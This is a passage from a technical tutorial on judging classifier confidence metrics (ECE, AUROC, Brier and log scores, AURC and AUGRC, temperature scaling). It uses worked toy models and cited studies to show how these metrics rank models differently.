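The three toy models all get 60% of the known-class inputs right, so accuracy cannot separate them. Side by side, their results are:

| Metric | Better if | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten bins | lower | 0 | 0.346 | 0.256 | A |
| Mean confidence on errors | lower | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.38 | C |
| Mean OOD confidence | lower | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | C |
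| Error AUROC | higher | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | B |
| OOD AUROC | higher | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | C |

Every model is best on at least one metric, and counting wins does not reliably identify the best model overall. Across ECE and the two AUROCs, model A beats model C on two of the three metrics, C beats B on two, and B beats A on two, so no model beats both of the others. With twenty bins instead of ten, model C's ECE rises to 0.56, and model B then beats each of the others on two of the three. The result of counting wins can therefore depend on the number of bins.

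The metrics rank models differently because they measure different properties. Readers can draw false conclusions when they treat a good result on one metric as evidence of a property that only another metric measures.

### Low ECE does not show which answers are wrong

Suppose a clinic accepts a model's six most confident predictions on the ten known-class inputs and sends the other four to a doctor. With model B, all six accepted predictions are right, while with model C they include all four errors. Model A has an ECE of 0 but gives every input the same confidence, so the clinic has to choose six at random and accepts 2.4 errors on average.

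*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) tested popular methods for improving calibration and found that they generally made errors harder to detect. On a 110-layer network for CIFAR-10, training with label smoothing reduced the AUROC for detecting errors by 9.07 percentage points. Mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels, reduced it by 3.83 points. The paper found a similar effect on ImageNet.

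For label smoothing, a likely reason is that it discourages very high confidence. Raising confidence on an easy image above the smoothed target does not lower the training loss, so easy correct answers end up closer in confidence to the errors.

A poor ECE can also mislead. Heiss and colleagues compared ways of combining several networks. One method, which calibrates each network and then averages their probabilities, came second overall on their other metrics but was among the worst on ECE. Averaging calibrated probabilities tends to produce underconfidence, which raises ECE even if the averages carry more information about which answers are right.

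### High AUROC does not make the probabilities trustworthy

Pignet, Regniez and Klein (2025), in *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring*, prove that in two-class problems on familiar data, a score achieves the highest possible error AUROC exactly when it ranks inputs by their true probability of error. The score's numerical values do not otherwise matter.

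For example, suppose a classifier meets three equally common kinds of input, with true error rates of 1%, 10% and 40%, and nothing distinguishes the inputs within each kind. Two sets of confidence values could be:

| True error rate | Calibrated confidence | Overconfident values |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.997 |
| **ECE** | **0** | **0.168** |
| **Error AUROC** | **0.81** | **0.81** |

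Both sets achieve the best possible AUROC, but a doctor who read the overconfident values as probabilities would expect 3 errors in 1,000 where there are really 400. The example also shows that the best possible AUROC can be well below 1, because even someone who knew the exact risk of every input couldn't predict which ones the classifier will get wrong.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* simulates 10,000 predictions from each of two models. One model's values are a shifted copy of the other's, so the two models have identical AUROCs but different calibration.

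Under dataset shift, a model can still separate the classes well while its calibration gets worse. In *CRS-Bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 15 pretrained image networks on photographs of skin lesions, photographs of retinas and chest X-rays. They left each network unchanged, trained a simple classifier on its features, and degraded the test images with blur, compression, noise, lower contrast or cropping. On the degraded skin images, two of the best networks, MedGemma and MedSigLIP, still separated the classes well, but their ECE rose by 0.113 and 0.094.

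Across 43 combinations of network and dataset, the loss of AUROC and the loss of calibration had a correlation of 0.63, so either one accounted for only about 40% of the variation in the other. AUROC in this benchmark measures how well a class's probability separates images of that class from all others. The result therefore doesn't directly show how well confidence ranks correct predictions above errors, but it does show that testing discrimination alone can miss a large loss of calibration.

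In some systems, AUROC and ECE get worse together. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026) tested a fraud detector in ten settings of varying difficulty, eight times each. Every setting with an AUROC of at least 0.94 had an ECE of at most 0.09, while every setting with an AUROC below 0.88 had an ECE between 0.18 and 0.37. An evaluator who saw only these results might conclude that one metric was enough.

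### Low confidence on errors is not error detection

Model C has the lowest mean confidence on errors because its confidence is low on everything, and a fixed threshold can make such a model look safe. A system that accepts only predictions with confidence above 0.5 would accept four errors from model A, four from model B and none from model C. But it would also accept none of model C's correct predictions, so with model C it would never give an answer. At a threshold of 0.95, it would accept six of model B's predictions on the known-class inputs, all correct, and none from models A or C. A claim that a model makes few confident errors should therefore include the number of correct predictions it makes above the same threshold.

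### Good OOD detection is not error detection

Model C detects OOD inputs perfectly but gives every wrong prediction higher confidence than every correct one. Real methods can also help with one task and harm the other. Galil and colleagues ran ImageNet classifiers 30 times on each image with dropout switched on and used the entropy of the averaged probabilities as an uncertainty score. This score consistently had a lower error AUROC than the same models' softmax confidence. In a companion study, the same technique detected images from unfamiliar classes well.

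Song, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification*, found a similar split between standard cross-entropy training and evidential training. Evidential training teaches a network to output an amount of evidence for each class, and a low total signals uncertainty. The table compares a complex evidential network with a simpler cross-entropy network on two collections of ultrasound images. A lower AURC is better.

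| Known images | OOD images | Training | OOD AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main collection | Fetal scans | Evidential | 0.960 | 0.083 |
| Main collection | Fetal scans | Cross-entropy | 0.936 | 0.051 |
| Second collection | Lung scans | Evidential | 0.920 | 0.013 |
| Second collection | Lung scans | Cross-entropy | 0.933 | 0.003 |

On the main collection, the evidential network was better than the cross-entropy network at detecting fetal scans but worse at ranking its answers on familiar images, as measured by AURC. The two networks classified familiar images about equally well, so a difference in accuracy is unlikely to explain the gap in AURC. On the second collection, the cross-entropy network again had the better average AURC, but it also had the better average for OOD detection, so which network detected OOD images better depended on the collection. This fits the weak link between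 OOD detection and avoidable error that Paplhám and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 images.

### What recalibration can and cannot change

Some differences between models disappear after a simple correction. Applying a well-chosen, strictly increasing function to the confidences can lower ECE a great deal. It also changes the two average-confidence statistics, but leaves both AUROCs unchanged.

Histogram binning assigns one value to each bin. This mapping is not strictly increasing, so it may merge different confidences or reverse their order. The next table shows the results for model B with bins of two widths, assuming that the held-out data resemble the ten known-class inputs. It also shows the results of temperature scaling, assuming that the model divides its remaining probability evenly among the other nine classes. A temperature of 1.85 then gives the lowest negative log-likelihood.

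| Version of model B | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | OOD confidence | ECE | Error AUROC | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.346 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.304 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Histogram binning, ten bins | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Histogram binning, five bins | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

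Temperature scaling removes most of the overall overconfidence. Mean confidence on the known classes falls from 0.93 to 0.68, while accuracy is 0.60. But ECE hardly improves, because confidence is now too low on correct answers and still too high on errors, and a single temperature cannot correct both.

With ten bins, histogram binning makes model B perfect on the known classes. However, the OOD inputs have a confidence of 0.90 and share a bin with the correct answers, so their confidence rises to 1.00 and the OOD AUROC falls to 0.3. Recalibrating on the known classes does not ensure that confidence is reliable on OOD inputs.

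With five bins, right and wrong answers fall into the same bin, and model B becomes identical to model A. ECE is again zero, but the confidences no longer indicate which answers are wrong. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for selective prediction for this reason. They also advise against vector and Dirichlet scaling, which adjust the classes separately, and cite experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues in which all three methods consistently lowered AUROC.

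Model A cannot improve in the same way as model B, because it gives all ten inputs the same confidence, and any function of that confidence is also the same for all ten. Model B has the worse raw ECE, so it is easy to miss from ECE alone that model A is uninformative while model B is miscalibrated.

Real networks can also have large calibration errors that are easy to correct. In six tests by Lin and colleagues, recalibration reduced ECE by 54% to 77% but changed AUROC by only about 0.001 on average. For DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, ECE on retinal photographs fell from 0.150 to 0.034. The AUROCs in these tests again measure how well the networks separate classes, so they do not show that the ranking of errors stayed the same.

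### How temperature scaling can change the ranking

The first section gave a pair of three-class inputs that change places under temperature scaling. The swap is larger in this example:

| Input | Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | 0.452 |
| Second | 3, 2.2, −10 | 0.690 | 0.538 |

The first input's maximum confidence is e² / (e² + 1 + 1) = 7.39 / 9.39 = 0.787 at T = 1 and e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.65 / 3.65 = 0.452 at T = 4. The second input's confidence overtakes the first's at a temperature of about 1.73.

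Very low and very high temperatures show why. When T is close to zero, only the strongest rival class matters, so confidence ranks inputs by the gap between their two largest logits. This gap is 2 for the first input and 0.8 for the second, which puts the first ahead. When T is very high, confidence is approximately

1/K + (largest logit − average logit) / (K × T)

The ranking then depends on how far the largest logit is above the average logit. This distance is 1.33 for the first input and 4.6 for the second, where the logit of −10 lowers the average. The temperature therefore controls how much the lower logits affect the ranking. With two classes, the distance from the average is always half the gap between the logits, so both rules and every temperature in between give the same order.

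Raising the temperature from 1 to 4 turns a correctly ordered pair into a wrongly ordered one if the first prediction is right and the second wrong, and corrects the order if the first is wrong and the second right. Temperature scaling can therefore raise or lower the error AUROC without changing any predicted class.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* is therefore wrong to state that methods like temperature scaling "do not impact the failure detection abilities" of a model, which is exactly true only for two classes. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a paper on language models that can decline to answer, correctly states that scaling never changes the decision and, with two options, never changes the ranking of inputs by confidence.

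The dependence on temperature can also make comparisons unfair. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) warns that someone could rescale a model's logits to make a softmax-based score look better or worse at selective prediction, without changing accuracy. It adds that no single scale is the natural choice.

One response is to choose the temperature that gives the best AURC on held-out labelled data, as *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) does. That temperature may not give good calibration. Another is to rank inputs by their largest logit or by the gap between their two largest logits. Changing the temperature doesn't affect either ranking, because it divides every logit by the same positive constant.

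### How much the ranking changes in practice

Studies disagree about the size of the effect. In 2023, Galil and colleagues applied temperature scaling to their 523 ImageNet classifiers and reported that it improved error AUROC for most of them, often considerably. The models that improved tended to have fitted temperatures below 1, while those with temperatures above 1, which lower confidence, tended to get worse.

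One conjecture is that the direction of the scaling mattered partly because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. A network may spread a little probability over hundreds of irrelevant classes, which lowers its confidence even when it has no serious alternative to its prediction. Lowering the temperature reduces the influence of those classes.

Rabanser and Papernot found much less benefit in 2025. They measured the selective-classification gap, which is the accuracy a perfect ranking would achieve at a given coverage minus the accuracy the model achieves. If the toy models answer six of the ten known-class inputs, a perfect ranking would have an accuracy of 1. The gap is then 0.40 on average for model A, 0 for model B and 0.67 for model C. Their summary measure is the average gap over all levels of coverage.

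They trained three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100 and compared four sources of confidence, averaging the results over five runs:

- **Plain softmax confidence** served as the baseline.
- **Temperature scaling** improved ECE for every network but left the gap largely unchanged.
- **Self-adaptive training**, which revises uncertain labels during training, slightly improved both.
- **An ensemble of five networks** reduced the gap the most and also improved ECE.

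The same conclusions about temperature scaling and ensembles held on CIFAR-10, on photographs of car models, and with the language model Gemma 3 4B on two multiple-choice tests. An ensemble can reorder predictions because its members disagree more about some inputs than others, whereas temperature scaling uses only one network's logits.

Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small network to predict a classifier's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-100, this network predicted errors substantially better than the classifier's own confidence did, with or without temperature scaling, which shows that the features contained useful information not reflected in the confidence. With the ensemble, the network gave little improvement.

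*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* also concluded that temperature scaling hardly improves error detection. This conflicts with the results for 523 models, perhaps because the studies used different networks. Ordinary training often makes networks overconfident, which leads to a fitted temperature above 1. Many of the 523 models had temperatures below 1, and scaling helped those most. An evaluator should measure the change in AUROC rather than assume it is zero.

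An evaluator also can't use a general rule to predict one metric from another. Across all 523 classifiers, ECE and error AUROC had a rank correlation of −0.44, so models with higher AUROC tended to be better calibrated. The correlation was −0.74 among 33 ResNets, but it was +0.76 among 28 XCiT transformers, where models with higher AUROC tended to have worse ECE.

The correlation between good discrimination and good calibration also varies with the data. For the medical image networks that Lin and colleagues tested, it was 0.76 on retinal photographs, −0.03 on skin lesions and −0.28 on chest X-rays.

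### When recalibration reverses an ECE comparison

The ultrasound study by Song and colleagues shows how recalibration can change the choice of training method. On the main collection, they compared three evidential networks with three cross-entropy networks, training each ten times. They fitted a separate temperature for each trained network on 219 images and tested it on 880 others. On the second collection, they tested two evidential designs and one cross-entropy design. The table gives the range of average ECEs in each group.

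| Collection | Training | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Evidential | 0.051–0.060 | 0.039–0.044 |
| Main | Cross-entropy | 0.077–0.085 | 0.025–0.031 |
| Second | Evidential | 0.048–0.057 | 0.013 |
| Second | Cross-entropy | 0.017 | 0.009 |

On the main collection, the evidential networks looked clearly better calibrated before temperature scaling, but the cross-entropy networks did after it. A single temperature could correct more of the cross-entropy networks' miscalibration, so less remained. On the second collection, the cross-entropy networks had the lower ECE both before and after scaling.

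Scaling only the evidential networks on the main collection would give them an ECE of about 0.04, against 0.08 for the cross-entropy networks, so evidential training would appear to halve the error. If only the cross-entropy networks were scaled, cross-entropy training would appear to have about half the error instead.

Evidential networks normally derive their probabilities from the amounts of evidence, but Song and colleagues applied softmax to the logits of every network. This made the comparison uniform, but the results do not show how the evidential networks would have compared using their usual probabilities.

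Scaling can also change the order of individual models. Among the 523 ImageNet classifiers, most families kept roughly the same rank, but the fastest versions of one design, HardCoRe-NAS, rose to have some of the best ECEs. A few models had a worse ECE after scaling. Galil and colleagues explain that the fitting procedure minimises negative log-likelihood, and reducing this does not always reduce ECE.

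### Recalibrate every model before comparing ECE

To compare the calibration of several models, an evaluator should recalibrate them all using the same method and the same held-out examples, but fit a separate temperature for each model. Using one temperature for all would favour whichever model it suited best. If a study trains each model several times, every trained copy needs its own temperature.

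A report should include the ECE both before and after recalibration. The ECE before recalibration measures how miscalibrated the model's confidence will be if users run it as supplied. The ECE after recalibration measures the miscalibration that remains after a simple correction, which is usually more relevant when choosing between training methods. If the developer cannot or will not recalibrate the deployed system, models should be compared on their ECE before recalibration.

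The report should also give the fitted temperature, and the error AUROC, OOD AUROC and average confidences before and after temperature scaling. With three or more classes, a change in AUROC shows how far scaling altered the ranking. If mean confidence on errors falls but the error AUROC does not rise, error detection has not improved.

For tests under shift, the evaluator should again report results both before and after scaling. Song and colleagues applied their most complex evidential network to 648 breast scans from the other collection, using the temperatures they had already fitted. The average ECE was 0.183 before scaling and 0.194 after. Repeated training runs differed by about 0.06, so the small increase may be chance, but scaling had worked on familiar images and did not correct the miscalibration on the new ones.

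## Scores that combine accuracy, calibration and ranking

When ECE favours one model and AUROC another, an evaluator can use scores that reflect several properties at once. The Brier score and the log score compare each predicted probability with the actual outcome. AURC and AUGRC measure how many errors a system lets through as it accepts more of its predictions.

### The Brier score and the log score

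Both scores compare a confidence c with an outcome y, which is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

log score = average of −ln(c) for right predictions and −ln(1 − c) for wrong ones

Lower is better for both. A wrong prediction with confidence 0.9 contributes 0.81 to the Brier average and 2.30 to the log average.

Most papers score all the class probabilities, not just the confidence. The log score is then the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, which is also the usual training loss. The Brier score is the sum of squared errors over the classes, as in the 2019 shift benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues. Some papers divide this sum by the number of classes, which changes the score of a prediction that gives ten classes equal probability from 0.9 to 0.09.

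Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability. Suppose a prediction has a 70% chance of being right. The table compares the two scores with the absolute error, which is not proper:

| Reported confidence | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
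| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The Brier and log scores are lowest when the model reports a confidence of 0.7, while the absolute error keeps falling as the reported confidence rises above 0.7. If the true probability is q and the model reports c, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (c − q)². Only the second term depends on c, so the score is lowest when c = q.

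Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) point out in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* that the error rate of a two-class forecast is also proper, but not strictly proper. Any probability on the correct side of 0.5 gets the same score, so the error rate does not penalize raising a forecast from 0.7 to 0.99.

On the ten known-class inputs, the toy models have Brier scores of 0.240 (A), 0.289 (B) and 0.335 (C), and log scores of 0.673, 0.765 and 0.875. Model A, which gives every input the same confidence, has the best score on both.

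Scoring only the confidence is fair for these models because they are equally accurate, but it can be very misleading when accuracy differs. A ten-class model that guesses at random with confidence 0.10 is right 10% of the time and has a confidence-only Brier score of 0.09, far better than model A's 0.240. The Brier score over all classes corrects this, giving the guessing model 0.90 and model A 0.62 if model A divides its remaining probability evenly. For the same reason, the confidence-only score can improve under a shift that greatly reduces accuracy.

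### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts. Group the predictions by confidence, and let n_k be the number with confidence c_k, acc_k their accuracy, acc the overall accuracy and N the total number of predictions:

Brier score = Σ_k (n_k/N)(c_k − acc_k)² − Σ_k (n_k/N)(acc_k − acc)² + acc(1 − acc)

The first term, reliability, is the average squared calibration gap, so lower values are better despite the name. The second, resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and higher values are better. The third, uncertainty, is the score of a model that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence.

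| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| B | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.289 |
| C | 0.335 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.335 |

The split shows that model A has no calibration error, but its confidence gives no information about which answers are right. The confidence values of models B and C fully distinguish right answers from wrong ones but are badly calibrated. If held-out data showed that model B's answers are right at confidence 0.99 and wrong at 0.85, recalibration would reduce its Brier score to 0, while model A's would stay at 0.240. Even temperature scaling, which barely improved model B's ECE, lowers its Brier score to 0.114. An uninformative model can therefore have a better raw Brier score than one that a simple correction would fix.

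*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its Brier score is below its uncertainty term, meaning that resolution exceeds reliability. None of the toy models, as supplied, passes this test.

Model C has full resolution even though its ranking is backwards. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) expresses resolution as the variance of the outcome rate across forecast values, and this variance doesn't depend on whether accuracy rises or falls with confidence. Accuracies of 100% at confidence 0.32 and 0% at 0.38 have the same variance as 0% at 0.32 and 100% at 0.38.

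Dimitriadis and colleagues use a version of the split that takes direction into account. They recalibrate the forecasts with isotonic regression, which never lets accuracy fall as confidence rises. The procedure computes the accuracy of each group of forecasts, starting from the lowest confidence. Whenever a group is less accurate than the one below it, the procedure merges the two and gives them their average accuracy, repeating this until no drops remain. Miscalibration is how much this recalibration improves the score, and discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than a constant forecast.

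Model C's two groups merge into one with accuracy 0.60, so its discrimination is 0 and its miscalibration is 0.095. Model B's groups are already in the right order, so it keeps its discrimination of 0.240. This version also doesn't require choosing bins. Murphy's formula is exact only if all predictions in a group have the same confidence. With ten equal-width bins, model C's terms would add up to 0.306 instead of 0.335.

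Dimitriadis and colleagues applied their version to 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger, where the uncertainty term was 0.244:

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| European weather-model ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| The same ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Forecast based on past climate | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
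| Purely statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

The uncorrected ensemble scored worse than a constant forecast would have, although it separated wet days from dry ones better than the climate forecast did. Correction removed most of its miscalibration but also some of its discrimination. Eighty-six days are too few to draw firm conclusions from the smaller differences, but the results show how a model with more information can still get a worse total score.

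The log score has the same kind of decomposition. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended it to strictly proper scores in general and to more than two classes.

### When better calibration makes predictions worse

A 2022 study by Gupta and Ramdas shows why a calibration metric should be reported with a proper score. They recalibrated image classifiers by histogram binning, one class at a time. Researchers normally rescale the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. Gupta and Ramdas found that skipping this step greatly improved their class-by-class version of ECE, but they reported neither accuracy nor a proper score.

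In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) used the isotonic split to analyse the same predictions from seven networks. The table gives averages over the networks. The Brier scores and their parts are per class and multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Recalibration | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.063 | 8.282 | 0.781 | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Binning, not rescaled | 0.009 | 7.177 | 1.832 | 89.0% |
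| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed isotonic, rescaled | 0.047 | 8.283 | 0.764 | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 0.039 | 0.702 | 0.327 | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Binning, not rescaled | 0.003 | 0.128 | 0.865 | 48.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Smoothed isotonic, rescaled | 0.033 | 0.703 | 0.320 | 77.3% |

Binning cut miscalibration by at least 85% on both datasets but more than doubled the error rate. Rescaling afterwards recovered some of the discrimination but none of the accuracy. Binning probably reduced accuracy because it gives many different probabilities the same value, so the leading class no longer stands out from the others. The smoothed isotonic method, which draws sloping lines between the steps of the isotonic fit, gave the best Brier scores because it improved calibration without losing discrimination.

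### How the log score treats confident errors

A single error can add at most 1 to the total Brier score when the score is computed only from the confidence in the predicted class, but the log score has no such limit. If a model makes 1,000 predictions with confidence 0.99 and gets ten wrong, its average Brier score is 0.0099 and its average log score is 0.056. If rounding then turns the confidence on one of those ten errors into exactly 1, the log score becomes infinite.

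Evaluators avoid this by setting a minimum probability. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), a study of error detection on CIFAR-10, uses 10⁻¹⁵. With that minimum, the one changed error raises the log score by about half, from 0.056 to 0.086, and the Brier score by 0.2%. The increase in the log score depends on the minimum, so a report should state which minimum it uses.

A heavy penalty makes sense if a confident error could be catastrophic, but it is less helpful when the error comes from a mislabelled test image. Reporting both scores shows whether a difference is due to a few predictions.

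### Selective prediction and AURC

Proper scores require probabilities, but many confidence scores are not probabilities, and many systems use confidence only to decide which predictions to accept. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, add that proper scores measure calibration and ranking together, so a model that ranks its predictions better can still get a worse proper score.

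In selective prediction, the system answers when confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains, perhaps by handing the input to a person. Two quantities describe its performance:

coverage = (number of predictions accepted) / (number of inputs)

selective risk = (number of accepted errors) / (number of predictions accepted)

A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold falls. For the ten known-class inputs, three points on each curve are:

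| Coverage | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

AURC is the area under this curve, which equals the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. It is 0.40 for model A, 0.09 for model B and 0.77 for model C. Unlike error AUROC, AURC also depends on accuracy, because each model's curve ends at its overall error rate.

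### Why AURC gives so much weight to confident errors

An accepted error adds to selective risk at every higher coverage, and it adds most when few other predictions have been accepted. If a share r of inputs have higher confidence than the error, its total weight is the integral of 1/coverage from r to 1, which is −ln(r). *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives an equivalent formula.

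An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one at the top 1% mark has a weight of 4.6. If the most confident of 10,000 predictions is wrong, that error has a weight of 9.8, about 14 times the weight of an error in the middle.

AURC can therefore favour a model that is both less accurate and worse at ranking. Consider two models with 20 predictions each, sorted from most to least confident:

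| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the errors | 1, 20 | 9, 10, 11 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Error AUROC | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.182 | 0.116 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.050 | 0.079 |

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal with real confidence scores on CIFAR-10. One method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC, mainly because a few of its 446 errors had very high confidence. The images behind such errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may magnify the effect of mistakes in the test labels.

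This weighting is sometimes appropriate. A user who accepts only the eight most confident predictions would get one error from the first model and none from the second. The objection is that AURC gives such cautious users a lot of weight even in applications that have none.

### AUGRC

Traub and colleagues proposed replacing selective risk with generalized risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of inputs. At 40% coverage, model C's selective risk is 1.00 but its generalized risk is 0.40. AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage. An error at fractional rank r, counted from the most confident input, now has weight 1 − r, so the most confident error counts only twice as much as one in the middle of the ranking.

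AUGRC depends on just two familiar quantities:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)²/2

Here acc is accuracy and AUROC is the error AUROC. The first term is the part of the score due to imperfect ranking. The second would remain even if every error ranked below every correct answer, because at full coverage the system accepts all the errors. Raising either accuracy or AUROC while holding the other fixed always improves the score.

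The toy models have an accuracy of 0.6, so the calculation is:

- **Model A:** 0.5 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.20
- **Model B:** 0 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.08
- **Model C:** 1 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.32

Model A's score depends on how the code handles its ten tied predictions and computes the area under the curve. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) averages over every possible order within a tie and joins neighbouring points of the curve with straight lines, which gives 0.20. Adding up the risk at the end of each step instead gives 0.22. The excess is the error rate divided by twice the number of inputs, so on a small test set it can change the result of a close comparison between models with different accuracy.

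To test whether the choice between AURC and AUGRC matters in practice, Traub and colleagues reran the 2022 benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues with 13 confidence scores on six datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the three best scores, or their order, on five of the six datasets. Rankings averaged over 500 resampled test sets were stable for each metric, so the changes were not just noise.

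### What later work adds

*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that AUGRC orders two confidence scores from the same classifier exactly as error AUROC does, because accuracy is the same for both. AUGRC is therefore useful mainly for comparing classifiers with different accuracy.

Like error AUROC, AUGRC ignores calibration, so it needs a proper score beside it. Together, the four scores give a clearer picture of the toy models than any one of them does:

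| Score (lower is better) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.289 | 0.335 |
| Log score | 0.673 | 0.765 | 0.875 |
| AURC | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| AUGRC | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Model C is last on all four, which was not apparent from the earlier metrics. The choice between A and B depends on whether someone will recalibrate model B or set its threshold from data. These figures exclude the OOD inputs. If the five OOD predictions also count as errors, the Brier scores for models A, B and C become 0.280, 0.463 and 0.237, which puts model C first. The AUGRCs become 0.30, 0.18 and 0.29, with model B still first. An evaluator who pools OOD inputs this way should match their proportion to the one expected in use.

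As with AUROC, averaging over every threshold can mislead. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that a policy can have a good area under the curve because it does well at coverages of 50–70%, yet be worse at the 80% coverage that a system uses. This happened in one of the paper's experiments.

*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) compares three uncertainty scores from an ensemble of five networks. By both AURC and AUGRC, maximum softmax probability ranked errors best and mutual information, a measure of disagreement between the networks, ranked them worst. With thresholds set for the same target coverage, using maximum softmax probability also led to the smallest share of malignant nodules wrongly given a no-biopsy suggestion, 0.14% against 0.39% for mutual information. However, slightly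 more scans were sent to a radiologist, 32.3% against 31.1%.

AURC depends only on where errors fall in the ranking, not on how serious they are. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can therefore have the same AURC although one makes much more serious mistakes. A system can also have a better AURC than another but a worse average utility. AUGRC has the same limitation when every error counts as 1, but Traub and colleagues allow evaluators to assign a different loss to each kind of error.

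### From costs to a threshold

If the costs are known, an evaluator can skip the averages and measure performance at the threshold the system will use. Suppose a wrong answer costs L and abstaining costs a. Accepting a prediction with probability p of being right has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, so the system should accept it if this is less than a:

accept if p > 1 − a/L

This is a case of abstaining when an input's expected loss is too high, a rule that Paplhám and colleagues trace to Chow's 1970 work.

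For example, if an error costs €500 and an expert's review costs €50, the threshold is 1 − 50/500 = 0.90. If an error costs only €100, it is 0.50. Assuming that the expert is always right, the total costs for the ten known-class inputs are:

| Cost of an error | Threshold | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €500 | 0.90 | €500 | €200 | €500 |
| €100 | 0.50 | €400 | €400 | €500 |

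In the first row, model B answers six inputs correctly and sends four for review, while the other two send everything. In the second row, model B loses its advantage because its confidence on errors, 0.85, is above the threshold. The rule works only if confidence is calibrated. A developer with labelled data could find that a threshold of 0.90 is still best for model B and bring the cost back to €200.

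When the costs are uncertain, the Brier score can be read as an average cost. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains that for yes-or-no decisions, the score is the cost of a model's mistakes averaged evenly over all cost ratios, up to a constant factor. The log score gives more weight to extreme ratios. For abstention, if an error costs 1 and the cost of abstaining is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, half the confidence-only Brier score is the average extra cost compared with knowing every outcome.

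Few real decisions involve such a wide range of cost ratios. Flores and colleagues therefore propose versions of both scores that average only over plausible ratios, such as 5% to 20%. For decisions with a fixed quota, such as 50 reviews a day, they recommend ranking metrics instead.

### Setting a threshold for a target error rate

Many users specify an error limit, such as at most 5% errors among accepted predictions, instead of costs. The obvious method is to choose the lowest threshold that meets the limit on labelled data. When Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated this with 200 labelled examples in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, the error rate on new data from the same source exceeded the 5% limit in 49% to 73% of trials. Trying many thresholds and keeping the lowest one that passes tends to select one that passed by chance.

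A safer method puts an upper confidence bound on the error rate. If a threshold fixed in advance accepts k labelled examples and every prediction on them is correct, an error rate of 5% or more would produce this result with probability at most 0.95ᵏ. That probability falls below 5% at k = 59, so 59 correct predictions with no errors are enough for 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Searching over 200 thresholds requires a stricter bound. In Zhou and Wang's setting, where the overall confidence level is 90%, the number rises to 149.

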